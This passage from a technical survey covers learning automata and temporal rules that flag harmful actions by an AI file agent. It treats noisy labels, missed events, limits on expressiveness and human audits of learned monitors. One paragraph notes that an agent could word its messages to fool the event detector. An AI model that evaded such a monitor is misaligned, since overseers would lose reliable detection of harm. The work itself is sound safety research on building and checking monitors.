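The sample sizes calculated so far assume that every record is correct, but real records can contain two kinds of error. *Label noise* is a wrong verdict on a run, for example when a reviewer sees that a file is missing, overlooks its backup and marks the run as harmful. *Event noise* is a mistake in the trace, where the labelling function misses an event, records one that didn't happen or mistakes one event for another.

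### When mistakes outnumber harms

Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs are harmful and reviewers get 5% of the labels wrong at random. They mark 95 of the 100 harmful runs as harmful, but also 495 of the 9,900 safe ones, so only 16% of the runs marked harmful are harmful. An independent second review of those 590 runs, with the same error rate, would leave about 115 marked harmful, 78% of them correctly. It would also clear about five harmful runs by mistake, and it would not include the five that the first review missed.

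A learner that must fit every label may find no rule at all, as Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, point out, even if only one example is wrong. They propose choosing the candidate that disagrees with the fewest labels. If each label is flipped independently with probability η, the true rule disagrees with a share η of them. A candidate that is wrong on a share d of runs disagrees with

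d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

With 5% flips, the true rule disagrees with 5% of labels, and a candidate that is wrong on 5% of runs disagrees with 9.5%. The learner needs enough runs to tell these two rates apart for every bad candidate at once. Angluin and Laird's proof gives

m ≥ 2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²),

where, as in the noise-free bound, N is the number of candidates, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted chance of failure.

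This formula overstates the cost of noise, because it asks for about 10,000 runs even when no label is wrong. Angluin and Laird mention that Laird had already found a bound that grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². One way to get such a bound is to consider only the runs on which a bad candidate and the true rule give different verdicts. The bad candidate can tie or win only if at least half of those runs have wrong labels. A standard estimate of that probability leads to

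m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / (ε(1 − 2√(η(1 − η)))).

The table applies both formulas to the file agent's 6,561 candidates, with 5% for ε and δ.

| Labels flipped | Runs, Angluin and Laird's bound | Runs, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,980 | 236 |
| 5% | 12,300 | 418 |
| 20% | 27,700 | 1,179 |
| 40% | 250,000 | 11,700 |

When the label error rate is near 50%, halving its distance from 50% roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* extends this result to classes of rules that may be infinite.

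Random flips therefore add surprisingly little to the number of runs needed. If one run in 10,000 is harmful and the machine must catch 95% of the harmful runs, 5% label noise raises the requirement from 2.4 million runs to 4.2 million. The learner doesn't need to be given the flip rate, because the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates is an estimate of it. The search can still be slow. Angluin and Laird prove that minimising disagreements is NP-hard even for rules that only join conditions with "and".

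All of this depends on the flips being random. Angluin and Laird cite a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that, for a wide range of rule classes, no learner can reach an error of 5% if an adversary chooses and labels 5% of the examples.

### One wrong label and an extra state

State merging is much more fragile, because a single label can veto a merge and leave an extra state in the machine.

RPNI learns the file agent's rule correctly from six traces, of which "ebd", "brd" and "d" are safe and "ed", "erd" and "eed" are harmful. Suppose the safe run "ebrd" is then added with the label "harmful". The node "eb" should merge with the start, but the wrong label prevents this, because a read followed by a deletion is now harmful after "eb" and safe after "b". The node can't merge with "e" either, because deletion is safe after "eb" and harmful after "e". It becomes a fourth state, in which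 reading a document makes it unsafe to delete. A solver that looks for the smallest machine would also need four states.

Worse, this one false alarm in the labels makes the machine miss a real harm. The correct merge would have given the state after "eb" the same transition for an edit as the start state. The new state has no transition for an edit, so a run such as "ebed", which destroys work, never reaches the harm state.

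*Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) sketches a more tolerant test. After a trial merge, the test counts how many observations for each state and event differ from the most common one. It rejects the merge only if at least that many mismatches would be very unlikely at the known error rate. Suppose merging "saved" and "unsaved" combines 100 deletions marked safe with 20 marked harmful. At an error rate of 5%, 20 or more wrong labels out of 120 would occur in about two samples in a million, so the test correctly rejects the merge.

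With only five harmful deletions, the same test fails. The probability of five or more wrong labels out of 105 is about 60%, so the merge goes ahead and the resulting machine permits every deletion. Testing the two histories separately would show that all five harmful labels follow an unsaved edit. The chance that five out of five labels are wrong is about three in ten million.

Another approach avoids hard merges. *DeepDFA* (2024) trains an automaton by gradient descent, as one would train a neural network. On data from random DFAs with 1% of labels wrong, it did better than the best recurrent neural network in most configurations.

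### A teacher who is sometimes wrong

L\* also treats every answer as final. It makes 23 membership queries for the file agent, and a teacher with a 5% error rate answers all of them correctly only 31% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 97% if the mistakes are independent, but would require 115 questions. A majority vote would not correct a misconception that all five reviewers share.

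Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, tested the case in which repeating a query doesn't help because the same trace always gets the same answer. The paper extends a 2022 paper of the same title. They generated random DFAs with roughly 20 to 60 states, drew traces averaging 99 events, and ran an optimised version of L\* with a noisy teacher for up to 250 rounds. In one experiment the teacher flipped verdicts at random. In another it changed random events before judging the trace. In a third it applied a second, consistent rule that also accepted traces whose running count ended at zero or below.

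Each cell below shows the share of traces the teacher got wrong, followed by the share the learned automaton got wrong.

| Flipped verdicts | Changed events | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1% → 12.6% | 4.0% → 21.5% | 1.2% → 2.6% |
| 0.5% → 4.4% | 0.92% → 5.4% | 0.25% → 0.40% |
| 0.25% → 0.33% | 0.38% → 1.3% | 0.14% → 0.21% |
| 0.15% → 0.03% | 0.12% → 0.03% | 0.08% → 0.11% |
| 0.1% → 0.006% | 0.08% → 0.002% | 0.025% → 0.035% |

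With random noise, the learned automaton is far more accurate than its teacher below a sharp noise threshold and much less accurate above it. Much of this is due to the random tests that replace the equivalence query. With Ye and colleagues' settings, the first round uses about 1,200 tests. If 1% of verdicts are wrong, about 12 of those tests would contradict even a perfect automaton, and the learner would add a state to fit one of them. The learned automata had on average about twice as many states as the originals.

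The counting rule has no such threshold. The learned automaton was always less accurate than the teacher, no matter how rare the rule's effects were, and it was usually closer to the teacher's distorted rule than to the original.

A fourth experiment used a rule similar to a harm rule. The original DFA rejected every trace that began with one forbidden sequence, but the teacher accepted a random half of those traces. Across about 300 such cases, the learned automata were slightly closer to rejecting all of these traces than to accepting all of them. A learner built to treat harm as permanent should do better, because the label of the shortest forbidden trace then determines the label of every trace that extends it.

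Most human reviewers would make too many errors to meet a threshold of 0.25%, but that figure comes from large random machines and long traces. A three-state rule with short questions is easier to learn. By contrast, the counting bound implies that a learner that pools its evidence can in principle cope with 40% label noise.

### A missing backup

Event errors accumulate over a run. If the labelling function makes a mistake at 1% of steps, it records 60% of 50-step runs without error, but only 13% of 200-step runs. Many of these mistakes are harmless; for instance, a missed read never changes the file agent's verdict.

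If the backup in "ebd" goes unrecorded, the result is a record of "ed" marked safe, which contradicts any genuine case of "ed" marked unsafe. State merging then can't build its prefix tree, because one node would need both labels. A SAT-based learner that keeps adding states until it finds a solution will run forever unless it checks for contradictions first.

The contradiction at least shows that something is wrong. Suppose the labelling function instead misses the backup in "eebd", and no other run contains two edits in a row. The run is then recorded as "eed" and labelled safe, which contradicts no other trace. From this record and the correct traces "ebd", "brd", "d", "ed" and "erd", the learner produces a three-state machine in which a second edit cancels the first.

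When records of the same sequence have conflicting labels, a tolerant learner adopts the majority label. If the agent did "ebd" 1,000 times and the labelling function missed 1% of the backups, ten records show "ed" with the label "safe". If the data also include 100 genuine cases of "ed" labelled "unsafe", the learner still treats "ed" as unsafe. If they include only three, it learns that deleting unsaved work is safe. The overall error rate matters less here than whether genuine cases of the harm are rarer than the errors that look like safe cases of it.

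### Beliefs instead of events

Parac and colleagues built Prob-IRM, a method that tracks how uncertain each event is, starting from the accuracy of the sensors and how common each event is. In their example, coffee machines occupy two of the 108 cells of an office grid, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time whether or not there is a machine. When the sensor fires, the probability that the agent has reached a coffee machine is only 65%, because the sensor could misfire in any of the other 106 cells.

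The agent then maintains a probability for each state of its reward machine. After every step, the new probability of state u′ is

Σ P(L) · ũ(u),

summed over all old states u and sets of events L that lead to u′, where ũ(u) is the old probability of u. Suppose the file agent is certain that its document is unsaved, and a backup then registers with 90% probability. It now gives 90% to "saved" and 10% to "unsaved". If it deletes the document, the probability of harm is 10%.

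To learn the machine, Prob-IRM draws ten ordinary traces from each uncertain one, including each event with its estimated probability of having occurred. It merges identical traces and weights each distinct trace by how often it occurred. The inductive logic programming system then searches for a machine that minimises the sum of its length and the weights of the traces it fails to explain. The agent learns a new machine when the current one predicts the outcomes of runs too poorly.

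Parac and colleagues also divide each example's weight by the number of examples with the same outcome, so that common outcomes don't swamp rare ones. This corrects the file agent's case, in which three genuine harms conflicted with ten false safe records, because the three harms are the whole harmful class and get a total weight of 1, while the ten false records are 1% of the safe class and get 0.01. But the adjustment is risky when labels are wrong. In the sample with 590 runs marked harmful and 9,410 marked safe, suppose a safe trace occurs 20 times and is wrongly marked harmful twice. Those two labels outweigh the 18 correct ones. With 5% label noise, about a quarter of safe traces that occur 20 times would have at least two wrong labels. Prob-IRM avoids this problem by assuming that the agent always knows for certain how a run ended.

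The researchers tested three office tasks on five sets of ten random maps, and three tasks with moving coloured balls using five random seeds. The probability that a reported event was real was 100%, 90% or 80%. In the main tests, only the sensors for the first events each task required were noisy. The comparison included a handcrafted reward machine, the earlier method ISA, which does not account for noise, and a recurrent neural network trained with the algorithm PPO, which has to learn what to remember.

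Agents with Prob-IRM took longer to train than agents with the handcrafted machine, but mostly performed as well in the end. The clear exception was the task of visiting four places in order at 80%, where one difficult set of maps lowered the results. ISA did well on the office tasks without noise and much worse with noise. The recurrent network never solved the office tasks reliably. It learned two of the three ball tasks, more slowly than Prob-IRM, and made no progress on the third.

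At 80%, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and failed badly with five. The researchers explain that the chance of recording a successful run without error falls exponentially with the length of the task.

The team also replaced the artificial sensors with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifier for decorations, the only thing in the office that the agent must avoid, had the lowest average F1 score, 0.59, compared with 0.94 for coffee machines. In another test, all the sensors for the coffee task were noisy, and the learned machine beat the handcrafted one. With the handcrafted machine, small probabilities of a false success added up until the episode ended early. The same kind of error can build up in a harm state that the machine can never leave. If the probability of a false detection of harm is 0.1% at every step, the estimated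 probability of harm exceeds 18% after 200 steps without harm.

Weighting can also lead the learner to ignore correct records. Parac and colleagues describe a task in which reaching either A or B counts as success. Including B requires another transition, which adds a penalty of 6 points, while ignoring the runs that reach B adds only 5. The best-scoring machine therefore leaves B out, even though no sensor made a mistake. A learned rule could omit a rare route to harm in the same way.

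### Formulas from uncertain traces

An earlier learner for temporal formulas tolerates wrong labels by accepting a formula that misclassifies up to a chosen share of traces. It uses MaxSAT, a version of SAT that allows some constraints to fail, and it still assumes that the traces themselves are correct. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes, 2026) replaces each recorded trace with a group of possible originals, made up of every trace that differs from the record in at most k places. Each place records whether one event occurred at one step. The formula needs to fit only one trace in each group.

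This resolves the file agent's contradiction if the log keeps a blank step where the missed backup was. The group for the safe record "edit, nothing, delete" includes "edit, backup, delete", and the harmful record needs no correction. However, the groups grow quickly as more errors are allowed. With 50 steps and four events, a record has 201 possible originals if it contains at most one error and 20,101 if it contains at most two.

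Fahim and colleagues ran ten small tests, four with a heating and cooling system and six with common patterns, and their method didn't return the exact formula in any of them. In the heating and cooling tests, the true rule was that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning must be on at the next step. In three of those four tests, the method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied". They consider their method's formulas closer to the truth than the MaxSAT learner's, and several are, but they didn't measure closeness numerically. Their method was also slower, taking up to 73 seconds.

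The most relevant pattern for safety was "x₀ never happens". The new method returned a formula that forbids x₀ only at the first step, and the MaxSAT learner returned "x₀ always happens". Part of the reason may be the error tolerance, which ranged from 14% to 25% of traces. A learner that favors short formulas will use that tolerance to ignore examples that would require a longer formula. If only 10% of the traces are harmful, a formula that permits everything is wrong on just that 10%, which is within the tolerance.

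### Noisy rewards

Rewards can vary even when labels and events are correct. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025), an agent mines ore and sells it at a fluctuating price, so the same sequence of events may earn 0.95 one time and 1 the next. A learner that must match every reward exactly either finds no machine that fits or builds a huge one that encodes the fluctuations.

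Their method assumes a known limit on how far a reward can stray from its average. It looks for the smallest machine whose predicted rewards all fall within that limit of the observed ones, then re-estimates the averages from the records. If a new run doesn't fit, it first tries shifting the predicted rewards, and adds states only if that fails. In ten trials on each of two tasks, it learned optimal behaviour, while Xu and colleagues' noise-free algorithm timed out on both. A simpler method that replays each surprising run and averages the rewards was slower at mining, and it got stuck in a farming task because the agent almost never repeated the same run five times. Without noise, all three methods did equally well.

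The guarantee holds only if noise in one reward doesn't hide the difference between two others. Suppose the file agent earns 1 for a safe deletion and −1 for a harmful one, but also receives a customer rating between −10 and 10. The limit must then be 10, and a single prediction of 0 fits both deletions, so the smallest machine no longer has to separate them.

### Errors that more data cannot remove

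Angluin and Laird give an example in which the average flip rate is below one half but the learner still prefers a wrong rule, because one kind of example has more wrong labels than right ones. This could happen with the file agent if reviewers look at "bed", see that a backup exists, and mark the run as safe 60% of the time. On 100 such runs, the true rule disagrees with 60 labels and the rule "never delete before the first backup" disagrees with only 40. The same proportions hold on 10,000 runs, so collecting more of them doesn't help. If nobody records the deletion of an untouched document, nothing else in the data favours the true rule.

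Repeated observations can mislead in a similar way. When Parac and colleagues' agent stays next to the suspected coffee machine, its belief that it has found coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then 96%, although each reading reflects the same situation. They found that this had little practical effect in their experiments. A language model that labels events could make the same mistake if it reads one ambiguous tool message several times and counts each reading as new evidence.

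An error is harder to detect when the labelling function always misses the same event. Suppose it recognises copies made by hand but not those made by a synchronisation service, and the agent always uses the service. Every "ebd" is then recorded as "ed". Suppose also that 2,010 runs include 1,000 safe runs mislabelled in this way, ten harmful runs correctly labelled "ed", and 1,000 safe runs without edits. If every run has the same weight, the learner learns that deletion is always safe. With Prob-IRM's class weights, the ten harmful runs have a total weight of 1 and the 1,000 mislabelled runs a total weight of 0.5, so it learns that an edited document must never be deleted. Adding more runs in the same proportions would not change either result.

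The first rule misclassifies only 0.5% of held-out runs, which looks like ordinary label noise, so testing on those runs would not expose it. An engineer can expose it by testing the labelling function directly, making one backup with each available tool in a sandbox and checking that each backup appears in the trace as "b".

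## Harms that the chosen events or a finite memory cannot express

Suppose the labelling function passes every test and recognises each backup the file agent makes. On Monday the agent edits a document, backs it up to the owner's disk and deletes the working copy. On Tuesday it does the same, but backs up to a scratch disk that the system erases every night, and by morning the edit is gone. Both backups happened, so "ebd" is the correct trace for both runs, although only Tuesday's run did harm.

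### Two runs with the same trace

An automaton receives only the trace. For both runs it starts in the same state, reads the same events and takes the same transitions, so it must give the same verdict. In symbols, if L(τ₁) = L(τ₂) for two trajectories τ₁ and τ₂, then

δ\*(q₀, L(τ₁)) = δ\*(q₀, L(τ₂)),

where L turns a whole trajectory into its trace and δ\* applies the transition function event by event. The argument holds for any number of states and any learning method. It also covers temporal formulas, reward machines and neural networks, provided they read only the trace.

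If 2% of "ebd" runs use the scratch disk, a machine that permits "ebd" misses all of these harms, and a machine that forbids it blocks 49 harmless runs for every harmful one. More data cannot help, because it would only improve the estimate of the 2%. An engineer might mistake the harmful labels for reviewers' errors.

A finer alphabet fixes this, with one event for a backup to the owner's disk and another for a backup anywhere else. Three states are still enough, and the counting bound rises only from 236 runs to 280. But someone has to realise that the disk matters. Conflicting labels on the same trace are a useful clue, because the full trajectories behind them may show the difference.

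Even when the traces differ, an automaton can fail if telling them apart takes more memory than it has. The table sorts some harder cases by what might help.

| What the harm depends on | Finer alphabet | Richer machine |
|---|---|---|
| Which disk received the backup | helps | does not help |
| A count without a limit | helps only if the labelling function counts | helps (counter) |
| Whether two values match | helps if the labelling function sees both | helps (register) |
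| Elapsed time | helps up to a fixed deadline | helps (clock) |
| How bad the harm is | helps in part | helps in part |
| Consent given outside the record | does not help | does not help |

### Counting without a limit

Suppose an agent starts with one copy of a document, each backup adds a copy, each deletion removes one, and harm occurs when the agent deletes the last copy. No DFA can express this rule. If a DFA has n states, then two of the n + 1 histories with 0, 1, …, n backups must end in the same state. Call their numbers of backups i and j, with i < j. After i + 1 deletions, no copies remain in the first history and j − i remain in the second, but the DFA classifies both histories the same way.

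*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) adds counters to a reward machine. Each transition depends on the state, the event and whether each counter is zero, and it can raise or lower the counters. The file agent's rule needs only one ordinary state, a harm state and a counter for spare copies. A backup adds one to the counter, a deletion subtracts one, and a deletion at zero leads to the harm state.

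If every run ends within 200 events, a DFA can also express the rule, but it needs 102 states: one for each number of spare copies from 0 to 99, one for "too many to lose before the run ends", and one for harm. The counting bound is then about 37,000 runs. There are only 6⁸ two-state machines with one counter that changes by at most one per event, so the bound for these is 347 runs. In this case the counter machine, though more expressive, is easier to read and needs less data.

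Counters make the machine harder to analyse. Bester and colleagues note that two counters are enough to simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a machine ever reaches its harm state. For a DFA, this check is routine. In their work, a person writes the machine, or a language model writes it from a description of the task, rather than an algorithm learning it from traces. *Scalable Learning of One-Counter Automata via State-Merging Algorithms* does address learning, for machines with a single counter.

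A counter that can only be tested for zero is awkward to use when a rule compares a count with another number. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) considers a task whose last step depends on whether an event has happened at least M times. Ordinary reward machines and counting automata need about M branches for this task. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) can store the count and compare it with M directly, so its specification stays the same length for every M.

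In one experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, an agent read a number N and later had to visit a particular square N times. Agents with RML learned the task for every N up to 10, while agents with counting automata failed above 3. The researchers had written those automata to recognise only numbers up to 3, so the result mainly shows how much a designer must specify in advance. For N up to 3, the faster version of the counting automata learned more quickly than RML. RML monitors can have infinitely many states, in which case standard learning algorithms that keep a table of states may never converge. The researchers also wrote their specifications by hand.

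### Comparing values

A user asks an agent to send a contract to Ann, and the agent sends it to Bob. If the only events are "name a recipient" and "send", this run has the same trace as a correct one. Separate events for 50 contacts would distinguish the two runs, but the automaton would need 52 states to remember who was named, and the counting bound would rise to about 400,000 runs. The automaton would also fail as soon as the user added a contact.

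The labelling function could instead compare the two names and output an event "sent to someone else". This works if the agent's state still includes the request when the agent sends the message. The automaton then needs only two states, but the labelling function now contains most of the rule.

A *register automaton* does the comparison itself by storing a value, such as the recipient's name, and testing later values against it. *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning* (Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) explains how a learner that can make queries discovers which values to store. If "name Ann, send to Ann" is safe and "name Ann, send to Bob" is harmful, the machine must store the name. Because the machine checks only whether the names are equal, the learned rule covers every other contact.

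The number of tests grows quickly with the number of values. After one stored value, a continuation with one more value needs two tests, one where the values match and one where they differ. A continuation with two more values needs five tests after one stored value and 17 after three different ones. In most cases, the new algorithm uses earlier results to choose a single test. For a login system with 12 states and four registers, it needed 225 tests, while the oldest algorithm compared needed 402. The worst-case query bound in *Scalable Tree-based Register Automata Learning* (2024) still grows exponentially with the number of registers.

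In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) learn register automata from labelled sequences of numbers by making random changes and mostly keeping those that improve accuracy. The learned machines, with two to six states and one or two registers, exceeded 99% accuracy on 17 of 18 artificial languages. Accuracy was 79% on the other, a rule about even counts that a small DFA can express exactly, so the larger search space can make a simple rule harder to find. Registers also make a machine harder to follow. One hand-drawn example, for a pattern in share prices, has only four states, but a reader must also keep track of the last peak, the last trough and the previous price.

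Temporal formulas can compare values too. In *Mining Beyond the Bools*, Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026) use a logic whose basic statements compare variables ("the player is at the hole") or describe changes ("x becomes x + 1"). Their program first looks for simple functions that explain every change in the records, then gives the resulting statements to the formula learner Bolt as if they were events.

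In a game where the player must cross a frozen lake without falling into one of three holes, four traces produced the rule "never move up". An agent that followed this rule moved down into a hole. After that failure was added to the data, the learned rule was to avoid two of the holes, and after one more failure, all three. With 12 successful and 12 failed runs, the method won all 50 test games on new board layouts. The best imitation methods won 42, even with 1,000 successful runs.

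Such a learner can discover only comparisons that show up in the data. When every training board in another game had a cliff of the same height, the method won 17 of 50 games on boards of varying size and cliff height, and extra traces made no difference. It also couldn't discover that 17 is an important total in blackjack, so the researchers added that number to the traces. Encoding numbers as separate bits would avoid the new logic, but it produced formulas such as "eventually bit 1 of x is true", from which a reader learns almost nothing. With the richer logic, however, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a controller can satisfy a given formula.

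### Rules about groups of objects

Suppose the agent may wipe a folder only when all ten documents in it have backups. A DFA needs a state for every possible set of documents not backed up, or 1,024 states, plus one for harm. *FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) instead uses first-order reward machines, which can put conditions such as "some blue checkpoint" or "all yellow checkpoints" on a single transition.

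Their method learned the right machine for all three tasks in a grid world. On the hardest task, an earlier learner without such conditions ran out of time because its machine needed two more states and twice as many transitions. A machine learned with two yellow checkpoints also worked with four or six. The richer language again made the machine smaller and easier to read, but the labelling function had to report each object's colour as well as its identity.

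FORM would not fully solve the folder problem. To check an "all" condition, the machine keeps a list of what it has observed since it entered its current state. If the agent backs up a report, edits it and then backs up a letter, the list contains a backup of each document, so the machine would treat both as saved even though the edited report is not. A designer could make every edit clear the list, but the agent would then have to back up every document again after each edit.

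### Time, severity and consent

If a backup service keeps a copy of a document for 30 days, deleting the working copy on day 2 may be safe, while deleting it on day 40 loses the document. A trace that records only the order of events is the same in both cases. Adding a "day has passed" event lets a DFA count to 30, but with a minute event it would have to count to 43,200.

*Timed automata* have clocks instead. *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics* (2026) reviews ways to learn them, including a version of L\* for machines that track the time since each event last happened, which the backup rule requires. One method for learning from fixed records allows only a single clock, which restarts at every event. If the agent reads the document between the backup and the deletion, such a machine has to use its states to add up the two gaps.

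Severity is harder to express because a harm automaton gives the same verdict for a lost comma and a lost year of lecture notes. Separate events for small and large edits would help, and a reward machine could give them different penalties. Signal temporal logic (STL), which describes measured quantities, can return a number instead of a yes or no. For the rule "never delete more than 100 unsaved words", deleting 400 words would score −300. But the score would be the same whether the words came from a shopping list or a will, so a person still has to decide how much each loss matters.

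Consent may leave no evidence in the record. If the owner tells a colleague in the corridor that the edits can be deleted, the full trajectory may be identical to one in which nobody agreed, and no labelling function or machine can then distinguish the two. A designer can add a recordable event by requiring the owner to confirm in the chat, but this changes the rule. It now blocks deletions that the owner approved only in person, and it permits deletions that someone else approved from the owner's account. For deleting unsaved work, the extra caution is probably worth the inconvenience.

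### Who chooses the events

None of these remedies can work until someone notices that disks, names or dates matter. An expert can write predicates, as ProbGuard's users do. A predicate can test exactly the relevant fact, and other people can read its code, but the expert has to anticipate which facts will matter.

Tool-call names take less work because the agent's software already records them. But Cho and colleagues still had to write separate extraction rules for each dataset, which required domain knowledge, and they leave automatic event discovery to future work. Tool-call names also omit arguments, so a "copy file" event is the same for both disks.

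Their results suggest that tool names can hide important differences. A single machine built from four language models' runs on customer-service tasks could replay every model's runs almost perfectly. The sequence of tool calls therefore seems to depend more on the task and the available tools than on the model, and a careful agent might look much like a careless one. How well a run fitted the machine predicted failure no better than chance, unsurprisingly, since the researchers built the machine from both successful and failed runs. Their better predictions used how unusual each step was, together with information missing from the tool names, such as message length and error rates.

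A language model can also define the events. In the system of Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, a model proposes categories for all the actions and results, merges those that seem equivalent, and then labels every step. This can handle messy text without an expert, but merging is risky. If the model combines "backup to the owner's disk" and "backup to the scratch disk" into "backup", it creates the Monday and Tuesday problem without anyone noticing. The researchers don't report any test of the labels' accuracy.

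### A readable machine with an unreadable detector

If a neural network detects the events, a reader can follow every transition of the automaton and still not know what makes the network report a given event. In an extreme case, the network could detect an event called "harmful deletion". The automaton would then need only two states and be trivial to read, but the whole rule would be inside the network. Critics can fairly say this defeats the purpose of learning an automaton.

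An engineer can test each detector separately. "Did this step create a backup on the owner's disk?" is a much narrower question than "Was this run harmful?", and a script can often check the answer against the disk. Separate tests revealed the weakness of Parac and colleagues' decoration detector, which a single score for the whole system could have hidden.

For 95% of 50-step runs to contain no event errors, the labelling function can be wrong on only about 0.1% of steps. Showing with 95% confidence that its error rate is this low takes about 3,000 tests without a mistake, and the result applies only to steps like those tested. It would no longer apply if the agent learned to word its messages in ways that fool the labelling function, because its steps would then differ from the tested ones.

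The reply is convincing for events that someone can check, such as whether a file exists or who received a message. It is much weaker for events such as "reasonable request" or "suspicious deletion", because reviewers may disagree about whether they occurred, and much of the safety judgement is left to the detector. An engineer can limit the problem by using ordinary code wherever the record has structured fields, and a neural detector only for facts that appear in prose.

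## Can people check a learned rule

Suppose the labelling function now reports every event correctly, so only the automaton can be wrong. Before an engineer installs the automaton, someone has to check whether it forbids and permits the right things. This check is called an *audit*. A common reason for learning an automaton instead of a neural network is that people can read it, so it matters whether audits work.

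### One wrong arrow

Suppose the automaton learned for the file agent is correct except that it treats reading a document as backing it up. One faulty training record could cause this, such as a backup logged as a read.

| Current state | e (edit) | b (back up) | r (read) | d (delete) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| saved (start) | unsaved | saved | saved | saved |
| unsaved | unsaved | saved | **saved** | harm |
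| harm | harm | harm | harm | harm |

In a diagram, the faulty machine would differ from the correct one by only one arrow, the one for a read, which leads to "saved" instead of looping back to "unsaved". As a formula, the faulty rule is G(e → (¬d W (b ∨ r))), which means that after an edit there is no deletion until a backup or a read. A hurried reviewer might approve this rule because looking at a document before deleting it sounds careful.

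The shortest trace on which the two machines differ is "erd", in which the agent edits the document, reads it and then deletes it. The correct machine classifies this as harmful, and the faulty one permits it.

An audit can involve several tasks, and the harder ones are more likely to find this mistake.

| Task | Question for the file agent | What it takes to find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a trace | Which states does "erd" pass through? | noticing that "saved" is wrong after "er" |
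| Judge a trace | Does the machine permit "erd"? | choosing this trace and knowing that it is harmful |
| Find a wrong transition | Is any arrow out of "saved" or "unsaved" wrong? | checking eight arrows against the intended rule |
| Approve the whole rule | Is everything the machine permits acceptable? | thinking of "erd" among infinitely many traces |

Trying random traces is a poor way to do the last task, because the machines disagree on only nine of the 256 four-event traces.

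### Why an automaton might be easy to read

Hammerschmidt and colleagues argue for automata because people can draw them, follow their computations step by step, and generate traces from them to see what they describe. They add that many engineers already know automata from designing systems. Their evidence comes from case studies, and they ran no experiments on readers. In the printer example, the software's deadlocks appeared in the diagram as thin strands of states hanging off the rest, which made them easier to spot than a misdirected arrow between two ordinary states would be.

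A better argument is that a reader can check infinitely many traces by checking one arrow at a time. The reader first writes down what each state means. In "saved", every edit has a newer backup. In "unsaved", some edit has no newer backup, and in "harm", the agent has deleted such an edit. The meaning of "saved" is true at the start. If every arrow preserves these meanings, they remain true after every trace, however long. The audit then consists of eight small checks, and the faulty arrow fails its check because reading a document does not create a backup.

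*Visual Designing and Debugging of Deterministic Finite-State Machines in FSM* (2020) describes a teaching tool based on this idea. Students attach a condition to each state, and the tool shows whether the condition holds as the machine reads its input. For the file agent, it would flag the mistake after "er", before any deletion.

However, a learning algorithm usually only numbers its states, so a reader has to guess what each one means. Someone reading the faulty machine might decide that "saved" means "the agent has checked the document", and every arrow would then seem reasonable.

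The smallest machine can be the hardest to interpret. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) converted neural networks that play Atari games into state machines. For Pong, minimisation reduced a machine with more than 380 states to three or four, but single states then covered screens that look quite different to a person. The file agent's "saved" state has a mild form of this problem because it covers both a document nobody has edited and one whose edits all have backups. Splitting it into two states would add four arrows but make each state's meaning simpler.

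Danesh and colleagues preferred to keep the large machines and simplify the drawings, for example by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. They also found that a plausible explanation of a diagram can be wrong. In all seven Atari games, they could remove every branch but one at each decision point without lowering the score, so it would have been a mistake to explain those branches as clever reactions to the screen.

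### Judging single cases

People do quite well when they only have to apply a rule to one case. Booth, Muise and Shah (2019), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, gave 25 people logical rules written as indented English lists. For each of 60 questions, participants decided what the rule implied in a given situation, such as whether a car would speed up. They answered 92.6% of the questions correctly and took 32.5 seconds on average. They made more mistakes on rules with negated groups, such as "none of the following". After a pilot study, the researchers had dropped two logical forms whose rules were so long that participants were unwilling to work through them.

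Those rules described a single moment, but a harm rule depends on the order of events. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic. Its main surveys covered 57 students, 29 researchers with some experience of the logic, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants judged whether traces satisfied formulas, translated formulas into English, and wrote formulas for English sentences.

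In the trace task, the researchers identified a specific misunderstanding in 82 of 728 answers, or about 11%. The translation tasks were harder:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| English to formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Some of these misreadings would matter for a harm rule, such as assuming an "always" (G) that the formula does not contain. Without its G, the file agent's rule becomes e → (¬d W b), which restricts only runs that begin with an edit. It permits "red", in which the agent reads, edits and then deletes. A reviewer who mentally adds the G would think that the formula applies to every edit.

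Many participants also did not realise that "until" requires the second event, such as the backup in ¬d U b, to happen. Greenman and colleagues report this error for half of the students in the larger group, 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, and two researchers.

An automaton avoids both problems because it has no temporal operators to misread, but people can still find diagrams difficult. In *Teaching Interaction using State Diagrams* (2022), children in grades 4 and 5 showed some understanding of which states could be reached, but were unsure how much to write when describing a diagram with a cycle.

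### Finding a wrong transition

The closest experiment to finding the file agent's faulty arrow used hand-made diagrams. In *Does Aspect-Oriented Modeling Help Improve the Readability of UML State Machines?*, Ali, Yue and Briand (2011) planted defects in diagrams of a lift controller and a video-conferencing system. Graduate students in Pakistan and China compared the diagrams with a written specification. In ordinary diagrams with 5 to 15 states, the students found on average between 19% and 28% of the defects, depending on the experiment.

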